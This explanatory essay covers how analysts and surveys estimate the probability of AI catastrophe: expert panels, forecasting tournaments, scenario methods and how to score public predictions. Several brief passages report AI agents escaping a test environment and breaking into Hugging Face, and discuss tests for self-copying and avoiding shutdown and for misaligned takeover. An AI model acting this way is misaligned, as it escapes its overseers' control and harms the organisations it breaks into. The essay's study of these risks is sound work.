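Data are scarce even for much milder events. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) considers what happens if many customers of an AI service run up high costs at once. It finds too few past cases to estimate how strongly such losses are linked, and suggests borrowing figures from cloud outages and faulty software updates.

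### Whether policy can use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on any estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic.

One way to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe is to reason from similar past events. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the kinds of events proposed for comparison, including accidents with mass deaths, because none helps to estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate the risk from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics connects an asteroid's size with how often one that size arrives. Data from nuclear tests also help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin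 harvests. No comparable theory connects small AI incidents with large ones.

That leaves personal judgement, but a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is almost no evidence of skill with very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows and reports the true probability, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Under one common scoring method, we would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of telling which was better. The same method gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher figure.

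They also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a guess is not such a reason. They therefore reject restrictions on AI development and favour policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

The usual reply is that a government cannot avoid relying on a probability, because every decision implies one. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of an AI-caused event that kills a million people in the next fifteen years. If the government values each life at $10 million, the event would cost $10 trillion. Halving a 0.2% chance of that loss is worth $10 billion, so the measure is worth buying if the chance is above 0.2%. A government that accepts these figures but rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as if the chance were below 0.2%. A reader commenting below the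 essay also argues that if the forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

This reply shows that governments need some view of the risk, but perhaps not a precise one. If the measure cost $100 million, it would be worthwhile at any chance above 0.002%, and most people who take the danger at all seriously could agree to it. If it cost $1 trillion, the chance would have to exceed 20%, and few forecasters go that high for the next fifteen years. The dispute over numbers matters most, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest, for measures in between, where the break-even chance falls within the range that informed people defend.

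According to another comment on the essay, astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it, but AI has no such baseline because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. A forecast of the risk from AI therefore already includes a guess about how hard people will work to reduce it, while a government needs to know how much one more measure would reduce it.

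### Writing the disaster down first

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from a different difficulty, which is that people have to think of a disaster before they can assign it a probability. The paper borrows the writer Nassim Taleb's term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of assuming that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen. The engineer with the 1974 list would have made that mistake.

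The proposed remedy combines two jobs that different people usually do. One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe that has never happened. Insurance underwriters, who price risks for a living, then estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do. An agency adds these estimates to those for disasters that have happened, publishes the story and the revised total, and commissions another story.

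Insurers already do part of this. The US Treasury requires them to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. One scenario had a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium over Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning, and specified the street corner and the wind. The insurers had to estimate only the losses, not the probability of the attack. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, also leaves out the probability where nobody can defend a distribution of losses. It recommends testing whether the organisation could withstand a severe but plausible scenario. Carpenter and colleagues also ask the underwriters for a probability, which is harder to estimate than the losses.

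Their mathematics shows how much risk an analyst misses by ignoring imagined disasters. Suppose a type of attack has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and would kill 100,000 people, which adds 100 expected deaths a year. An analyst who looks only at history, and accounts for a quarter of such possibilities through luck or casual reading, misses 75 of those 100 deaths. This result follows almost directly from assuming that the underwriters' errors cancel out on average. If the underwriters consistently overestimate the risk, each new story makes the total less accurate.

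Carpenter and colleagues recognise this danger and want the writers and underwriters to work separately, so that people who did not invent the story can call it absurd. This should help counter the writers' enthusiasm for their own stories, but it would help less if both groups had absorbed the same fears from the news. The underwriters would also have to assess the risk of a whole family of similar attacks, because the chance of that particular bomb on that particular corner is close to zero.

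An underwriter's probability for an unprecedented event is still a judgement, so the method doesn't overcome Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. But it produces reasons that other people can check. Someone who doubts the total can see which step of which story contributes most to it, and a government can look for the step that is cheapest to block. Publishing the stories is risky, however, because terrorists could learn from them. Carpenter and colleagues also suggest keeping some secret in case a misaligned AI system reads the published ones and chooses a method that nobody has imagined instead.

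## What expert surveys and forecasting tournaments found

Researchers have asked hundreds of AI specialists and experienced forecasters to estimate the probability of an unprecedented AI disaster. The answers range from well under 1% to 70%, largely because some researchers asked about an event that kills 50 people and others asked about the end of humanity.

### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, and asks superforecasters and members of the American public the same questions. In its ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median answers of 62% from the experts, 70%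 from the superforecasters and 35% from the public.

The institute also asked when the event would happen, assuming it does. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Because these forecasts are conditional, the overall chances are lower. Multiplying them by the experts' 62% chance that the event happens gives roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. For the superforecasters, the overall chances are about 18% and 35%.

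Multiplying medians gives only an approximate result, because the expert with the middle answer to one question may not have the middle answer to the other. If panelists took "if it happens" to mean at any time, including after 2050, the overall figures would be higher, though they could not exceed 25% and 50%.

If "by 2031" means by the end of that year, the experts' answers imply an annual hazard of about 3% until then, 5% from 2032 to 2035 and 4% from 2036 to 2050. At those rates, the cumulative probability would reach about 46% by the end of 2041 and pass 50% around 2044. Counting from the end of 2026, the typical expert therefore gives such an event about a one in six chance within five years and nearly an even chance within fifteen.

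Panelists most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or errors AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. None of these is an AI takeover, so someone who thinks Christiano is wrong about takeover could still accept the 62%.

The $100 billion damage threshold is much higher than the 50-death threshold. If a life is valued at $10 million, 50 deaths are equivalent to $500 million of damage, or 1/200 of the damage threshold. A fairly ordinary industrial accident could kill 50 people. NotPetya, the costliest cyberattack on record, is usually estimated to have caused about a tenth of the damage needed to meet the threshold.

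The panel's dates suggest that few of its members count Israel's use of the Lavender targeting software in Gaza as such an event.

### A tenth of humanity

In the same survey, the institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population (more than 800 million people today) within five years. Panelists gave separate forecasts for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the experts' median answers.

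| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises the difference as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030, the increase is more than twelvefold, although the risk is still only 1%.

Each row assumes a different speed of AI progress, and nobody knows which is right, so an overall forecast has to weight the two rows by likelihood. If rapid progress has a 25% chance and every other outcome is treated as slow, the overall forecast is about 0.3% by 2030 (0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.08%) and 2% by 2050. Both figures would be higher if moderate progress were treated as more dangerous than slow progress.

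The experts' own weights for the scenarios would be better to use, but the institute had trouble measuring them. In an earlier survey, it asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best description of AI. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, and the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a forecaster who was certain that progress would be moderate would still answer 23% if she expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording after criticism from titotal and others, according to an update to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

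Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The experts' median forecast is a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

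They also estimated the risk of a catastrophe of this size from any cause. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert puts the risk at 15% by 2100 and attributes about two thirds of it to AI. If AI progresses slowly, AI's share of the risk is about 30%. Some panelists found it hard to imagine a catastrophe in which AI plays no part, while others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial on their own.

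Christiano's forecast is far above the panel's, even the panel's forecast for rapid progress. In September 2026 he gave a 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years. If we assume, without evidence, that half of such events would kill a tenth of humanity, his forecast implies a 7.5% chance of that many deaths by September 2029. The median expert gave a 1% chance by 2030.

The survey closed a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and five months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, so the panel answered without some of the evidence that alarms him. In the previous survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the panel's experts and superforecasters had already raised their expectations of AI's impact over the preceding nine months.

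*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's tenth survey, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026 and covered the benefits of AI. The median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. If that difference grows steadily from zero in 2026, rapid progress would save about 14 million lives by 2050. But rapid progress also adds four percentage points to the risk of losing at least 800 million people by then, which amounts to at least 32 million expected deaths. This crude comparison leaves out every other disease that AI might help cure, but it shows how a small chance of an enormous disaster can outweigh a large and likely benefit.

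### The one-in-five figure

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher number for the next five years. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland consulted 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They held three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

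The researchers sorted AI risk into 24 kinds, from discrimination to weapons. For each kind, experts divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They assumed "business as usual", in which companies and governments would continue their existing practices but add no new safeguards specific to AI.

"Dangerous capabilities" had the highest average estimate, a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030 (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). This category covers AI systems with abilities such as deception, hacking or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or malfunction. AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21.0%. Both estimates fell to about 12% on the assumption that companies and governments would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

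The 21.5% covers more than the chance of a million deaths. MIT FutureTech's published scale defines "catastrophic" separately for ten kinds of harm. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would a loss of $100 billion, the collapse of infrastructure across a continent, a total surveillance state or a global breakdown of truth and trust. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that any of them reached. An expert who expected AI to cause a financial crash and no deaths could therefore put all 100 points on "catastrophic".

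If each life is valued at $10 million, a million deaths are equivalent to a $10 trillion loss, a hundred times the $100 billion financial threshold. A financial loss is therefore the easier way to reach a "catastrophe" in the Delphi study, while deaths are the easier way to reach the 50-death event in the panel's survey. The two results have very different implications for deaths, even though both thresholds include $100 billion.

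The financial scale also has a gap. "Severe" losses end at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones begin at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither. Saeri and colleagues originally started the catastrophic level at $10 billion but raised it because some AI risks may already cause that much damage in a year.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with a one-in-five chance that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause "mass harm that could kill millions" within five years. The actual threshold, which also covers financial and intangible harms, appeared several paragraphs later. A reader who stopped at the first sentence would wrongly conclude that experts had estimated a 20% chance of millions of deaths. That sentence also counts gaining the capabilities alone, although the 21.5% estimate is for catastrophic harm from them.

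Another of the study's results shows the problem with this reading. The experts gave false or misleading information a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm. They may have been thinking of a breakdown in public trust, which is easier to imagine than a million people dying because AI systems misinformed them.

Some accounts were more careful. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers' own summary, says that catastrophic outcomes "could include" a million deaths, and lists the other outcomes that would qualify. PPC Land's trade-press article *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* lists financial losses, damage to infrastructure and harm to democracy alongside the deaths.

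Treating the risks as independent would also be a mistake, because they overlap heavily. An AI-designed biological weapon, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The experts gave 18 of the 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring that the experts think at least one catastrophe is highly likely.

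### Four months of argument in 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The organisers paid them for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. These figures cover all causes, including nuclear war and engineered diseases. The groups disagreed most about AI. Specialists gave a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%.

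Their forecasts for 2030 were much lower. The groups' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. For the same threshold, the 2026 panel's estimate of 0.08% under slow progress is within that range. Its estimate of 1% under rapid progress is higher, even though it covered only a little more than half as much time.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side substantially changed the other's views. Some participants who commented below the announcement blamed the format, which relied mostly on written comments. One recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten the details of his forecast. Another wished for live calls to find out why people disagreed.

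### Why the two sides still disagreed

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with live calls and a smaller group. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The worried participants were all specialists recommended by people at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and in the wider effective altruism movement. Because the institute chose people who disagreed, neither group's median shows what specialists or forecasters in general believe.

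Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse so complete that the world economy or population would stay tiny for at least a million years. After eight weeks, the worried group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk began to get from politicians and the public after GPT-4 came out.

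The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

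On average, a forecaster must expect a test to leave her belief unchanged. The institute gives the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and thinks a certain test has a 20% chance of a reassuring result. That result would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and any other result would raise it to 29.7%. The weighted average is still 25% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%). She will therefore most likely become slightly more worried, even though the test could reassure her a great deal. If both sides had agreed that some question would settle the matter, and on its probable answer, they would already have held similar views.

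In the July 2026 break-in, agents escaped a test environment but did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure. The incident is therefore relevant to this question but doesn't clearly settle it. It should matter more to the sceptics than another theoretical argument would, because they said real-world demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds.

The worried group and the sceptics differed over how soon AI would become far better than people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median year for AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics. Different expectations about whether powerful AI will arrive seem to explain little of the disagreement, because both groups thought it about 90% likely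 that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important mental work. Misunderstanding also seems to explain little of it, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The worried group and the sceptics were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and widespread misery. The worried group's median forecast was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. A 30% risk spread evenly over a thousand years is about 0.04% a year, so the sceptics can consider AI a serious danger and still expect little of the harm by 2100.

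### Surveys of AI researchers

Forecasting tournaments take dozens of hours, so few people can take part. AI Impacts instead sends short surveys to thousands of AI researchers. Its 2023 survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, drew 2,778 responses. Researchers gave a median chance of 5%, and a mean of 14.4%, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power within 100 years.

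Müller and Bostrom ran a smaller survey in 2012 and 2013, published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to judge the long-run effect on humanity. On average, respondents gave existential catastrophe an 18% chance. The question had no time limit, so this figure cannot support a five-year or fifteen-year forecast.

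That 18% depends heavily on who answered. Müller and Bostrom invited four groups.

| Group | Invited | Responded | Average chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Conferences on human-level AI | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |

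The two most worried groups had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised, and they were the most likely to reply. Weighting each group by the number of people invited, rather than the number who replied, lowers the average to about 12%. This still assumes that the people who did not reply agreed with the members of their group who did.

Müller and Bostrom also describe a poll from the early 1970s, in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked British and American computer scientists about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

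### The results together

| Survey | Respondents | Threshold | Window | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | By 2031 | None | About 16%, worked out from medians |
| Same | Experts | Same | By 2035 | None | About 31%, worked out from medians |
| Same | Experts | Same | By 2050 | None | 62%, median |
| Same | Superforecasters | Same | By 2050 | None | 70%, median |
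| Same | Experts | More than a tenth of humanity dies | By 2030 | Slow or rapid AI progress | 0.08% or 1%, medians |
| Same | Experts | Same | By 2050 | Slow or rapid AI progress | 1% or 5%, medians |
| Same | Experts | Same | By 2100 | Slow or rapid AI progress | 2% or 10%, medians |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | AI risk specialists | A million deaths, $100 billion or severe intangible harm | By late 2030 | No new AI safeguards | 21.5%, mean, for dangerous capabilities |
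| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI specialists | Human extinction | By 2100 | None | 3%, median |
| Same | Superforecasters | Same | By 2100 | None | 0.38%, median |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2023 | Worried specialists | Extinction or permanent collapse | By 2100 | None | 20%, median |
| Same | Sceptics | Same | By 2100 | None | 0.12%, median |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or permanent loss of power | 100 years | None | 5%, median; 14.4%, mean |
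| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Mixed AI experts | Existential catastrophe | No limit | Machines can do most human jobs | 18%, mean |

The years in the table are when people answered, not when the researchers published.

### Means and medians

If nine forecasters say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10%. Forecasts of catastrophes are often skewed this way, because no answer can be below zero but a few are very high. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean was almost three times the median. Saeri and colleagues' 21.5% is a mean, so a minority of very worried specialists may explain part of the gap between it and other results.

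The mean suits a reader who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, because it gives weight to the worried minority, who might be correct. But if some of the high answers come from carelessness or a misread question, the median is safer.

Neither average shows how much the forecasters disagreed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and about half to differences between experts. Asking more experts would give a more precise median, but it would not make individual experts surer or bring their views closer together.

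### The effect of wording

In one experiment linked to the 2022 tournament, members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. People who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of rare events, gave 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

Commenters on the tournament announcement disagreed about what this means for experts. One wondered whether the usual expert figures of a few per cent would also fall sharply if researchers asked for odds. A member of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter suspected that the examples of rare events had lowered the answers more than asking for odds had. Nobody in the discussion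 knew how large the effect would be for experts, though even a hundredth of it would matter.

AI researchers are also subject to such effects. AI Impacts asked some of its respondents how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 10%, twice the median for AI causing the same outcomes in any way. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the wording must have affected the answers, perhaps by bringing a particular disaster to mind.

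### Who answers

People who worry about AI are probably more willing to fill in a survey about its dangers. In the Delphi study, researchers invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them (about 20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. Participants rated only the risks they knew best, so the 21.5% comes from people who had chosen dangerous capabilities as an area of expertise. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be unusually worried about that risk.

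The 2022 tournament had a similar problem. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. More than half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. A commenter suggested that the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas, which would tend to raise their estimates.

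Selection can also lower the estimates. Superforecasters earned the title on questions that mostly resolved within two years, where "nothing much will change" is often a good answer. The habit of predicting little change could make their estimates too low for a technology that might change the world quickly. Skilled forecasters do not always give low estimates, however. Samotsvety, a team with an excellent forecasting record, put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier AI catastrophe.

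### Experts and superforecasters

The superforecasters gave a higher median than the experts for the 50-death event but lower figures for extinction, where past events offer the least guidance and estimates depend most on theory. In the 2023 project, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted arguments that need many steps. The worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when people arrived on most continents.

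In the 2022 tournament, participants who were best at predicting what others would say also gave lower risks of catastrophe. This doesn't show that the lower estimates are more accurate, because predicting other people's opinions is different from predicting the future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 shorter-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

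The two sides may agree more about what to do than about the probabilities. Several of the 2023 sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One said governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

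## How to judge a public prediction

Survey organisers set the wording of a question before anyone answers it. But most public predictions come from interviews and online posts, and people argue afterwards about what the prediction meant.

In November 2014 Elon Musk wrote that the "risk of something seriously dangerous happening" with AI was five years off, "10 years at most". Benson reports in *Elon Musk thinks robots could turn on us* that Musk had sent the message privately to John Brockman, publisher of the website Edge, and that it appeared there by accident. Musk's spokespeople confirmed he wrote it, according to IBTimes' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*. The five years ended in November 2019 and the ten in November 2024, so it should be easy to say whether he was right.

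### One comment, three scores

If Musk meant that AI as able as people (AGI) would cause a disaster, he was wrong. This is the most natural reading of his prediction, because he said he was not talking about narrow AI (software built for one kind of task) and he mentioned "digital superintelligences" escaping onto the internet. Reese, in *Elon Musk Predicted Artificial Intelligence Would Be 'Seriously Dangerous' by 2019*, also took him to mean AGI. At the end of 2024, no AI system could match people across most mental work, and none had escaped its developers and caused a disaster.

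Musk said he was not referring to narrow AI. Anyone who ignores that can count his prediction of something seriously dangerous as correct, because Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018, well within the five years. One commenter in *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, had an even looser standard and would have counted mass unrest after bots took a tenth of all jobs.

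A strict reader could refuse to score Musk's prediction because he forecast a risk, not an event. If the risk of a disaster was 5% and no disaster came, he was still right about the risk, and nobody can now measure what the risk was in 2019. People who agree on everything that happened in those ten years can therefore call it a hit, a miss or neither.

It would be unfair to expect careful wording in a private email, but Musk has since made public predictions that are easier to check. One was that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* rates this forecast "mostly false", but adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge.

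People who think AI is safe make vague predictions too. In the LessWrong discussion, an AI developer who called the fears pseudo-scientific expected "trans-sapient performance" by 2018. When someone asked him to define the term, he said it meant beating humans on "a sufficiently wide benchmark", and that he could not disclose more.

### "More like five years than 50 years"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the Guardian a forecast in February 2024 that is still unresolved. Slashdot's *Luddite tech skeptics see bad outcomes for labor and humanity* quotes him as saying that humanity's remaining time looked "more like five years than 50 years". He added, "Could be two years, could be 10." HOLO's *AI Researcher Anticipates Apocalypse in Five Years* (2024) left this range out of its headline.

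The two-year mark passed in February 2026, but that does not refute the prediction, because he said only that it could take two years. The five-year mark is February 2029 and the ten-year mark is February 2034. Taken literally, the prediction even allows for a catastrophe in early 2051, because 27 years is closer to five than to 50. The fairest reading is probably that five years is his rough median and two to ten years is the range he finds plausible. On that reading, he will have been wrong if humanity is doing well in 2034.

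Yudkowsky has been too early before. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion recalls a 2002 interview in which he said that, a few years earlier, he had expected the singularity, when AI surpasses people and transforms the world, between 2008 and 2015. To be cautious, he would tell others 2005 to 2020.

### The Rees and Pinker bet

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, predicted on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, that a biological attack, or an accident with the same effect, would cause a million casualties at once. They all had to occur within six months, and those six months had to begin before 2021. In 2017 Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, bet $400 against him, with the winnings to go to charity. The bet was not about AI, but it is one of the few public bets on mass deaths that have reached their deadline.

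Covid-19 then killed far more than a million people. Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, so he had won if the virus leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Pinker had won if it jumped from animals to people. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus came from animals. But in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees 2021), the two men write that they agreed at once to wait for better evidence.

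In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win if at least two of 11 named public health agencies had said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Shortly before the deadline the science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, checked the list and found that none had. One of the agencies, Public Health England, no longer existed. The rule therefore favoured Pinker, who told Ridley he would probably win.

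Pinker put the chance that the virus had leaked from a laboratory at 60%, according to The Spectator's *Wuhan wager*, and Rees also thought a leak was more likely than not. Yet Pinker would still win under their rule. The rule was clear, but the result depended on whether health agencies took a position, and Pinker would win if none did. They could have avoided this by agreeing to cancel the bet unless some agency took a side.

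Even with a perfect rule for deciding the winner, the bet would have revealed little about how far apart the two men's estimates were. Gwern notes in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* that the site requires even odds, so someone who cares only about winning should bet against an event whether they think its probability is 49% or 0.01%. Rees also "fervently hoped to lose", and $400 for charity is too little to show how sure either man was.

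Betting on a number is much better than arguing over an adjective such as "severe". On Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan describes a ten-year bet he won against Raphael Franck, a French-Israeli professor, about terrorism and riots in France, with a threshold of 500 deaths. Caplan thinks nearly everyone would have said he lost if they had argued instead about whether terrorism and riots would be a "severe problem".

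### Which way forecasters have erred

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of old AI predictions. It used a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Those dates often differed by 50 years or more, and 34 of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Fifteen had already failed, and these clustered in the same way.

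The study also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that Armstrong and Sotala misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so people such as Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala both acknowledge the error.

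The clustering mostly remains after the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those from people working specifically on AGI put its arrival 10 to 25 years away, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. He warned that the data were very sparse.

All 15 failed predictions were too early, but that does not show that AI forecasters are usually too early. Until someone builds human-level AI, a prediction can fail only when its date passes, so predictions that are too late cannot yet appear on the list.

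Forecasts of AI test scores can be checked sooner, and those made in the 2022 persuasion tournament were too low. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with results on three AI tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The largest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

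The same experts and superforecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

Overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace *AI 2027* described. For example, Lifland and Kokotajlo had predicted a score of 85% on a set of programming problems by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. They underestimated OpenAI's annual revenue, however, predicting $18 billion when it reached about $20 billion.

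Their grade depends on how they calculated it. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph they had published, which contained an error. If they had averaged their 15 predictions individually, the overall pace would have been 75% of what they predicted. They averaged by category instead, which gave a lower figure, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. According to a reply on Second Thoughts, apparently from the graders, one very low score came mostly from a change in their estimate of how much AI had been helping researchers at the start.

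It is also debatable whether the scenario was a forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. The group wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the scenario's co-authors, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

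Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters in general overestimated progress on AI tests in 2025, although its author did not think forecasters as a whole should change their views much. Three years earlier, the tournament's forecasters had underestimated progress on similar tests. A reader therefore cannot correct AI forecasts by always adding or subtracting a few years.

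### Being right about AI and being right about deaths

A forecaster who has predicted AI's abilities well deserves some trust about when the next ability will arrive, but there is little evidence that this trust should extend to forecasts of deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate the tournament's participants were on the 38 questions with known answers and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

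That result rests on only 38 questions, most of them not about AI. But there is good reason to expect that skill at one forecasting task won't carry over to another. Armstrong and Sotala summarise research showing that experts do best when problems repeat and they quickly learn whether they were right. People who forecast test scores now get that feedback every few months, while people who forecast AI disasters that kill a million people have never had any.

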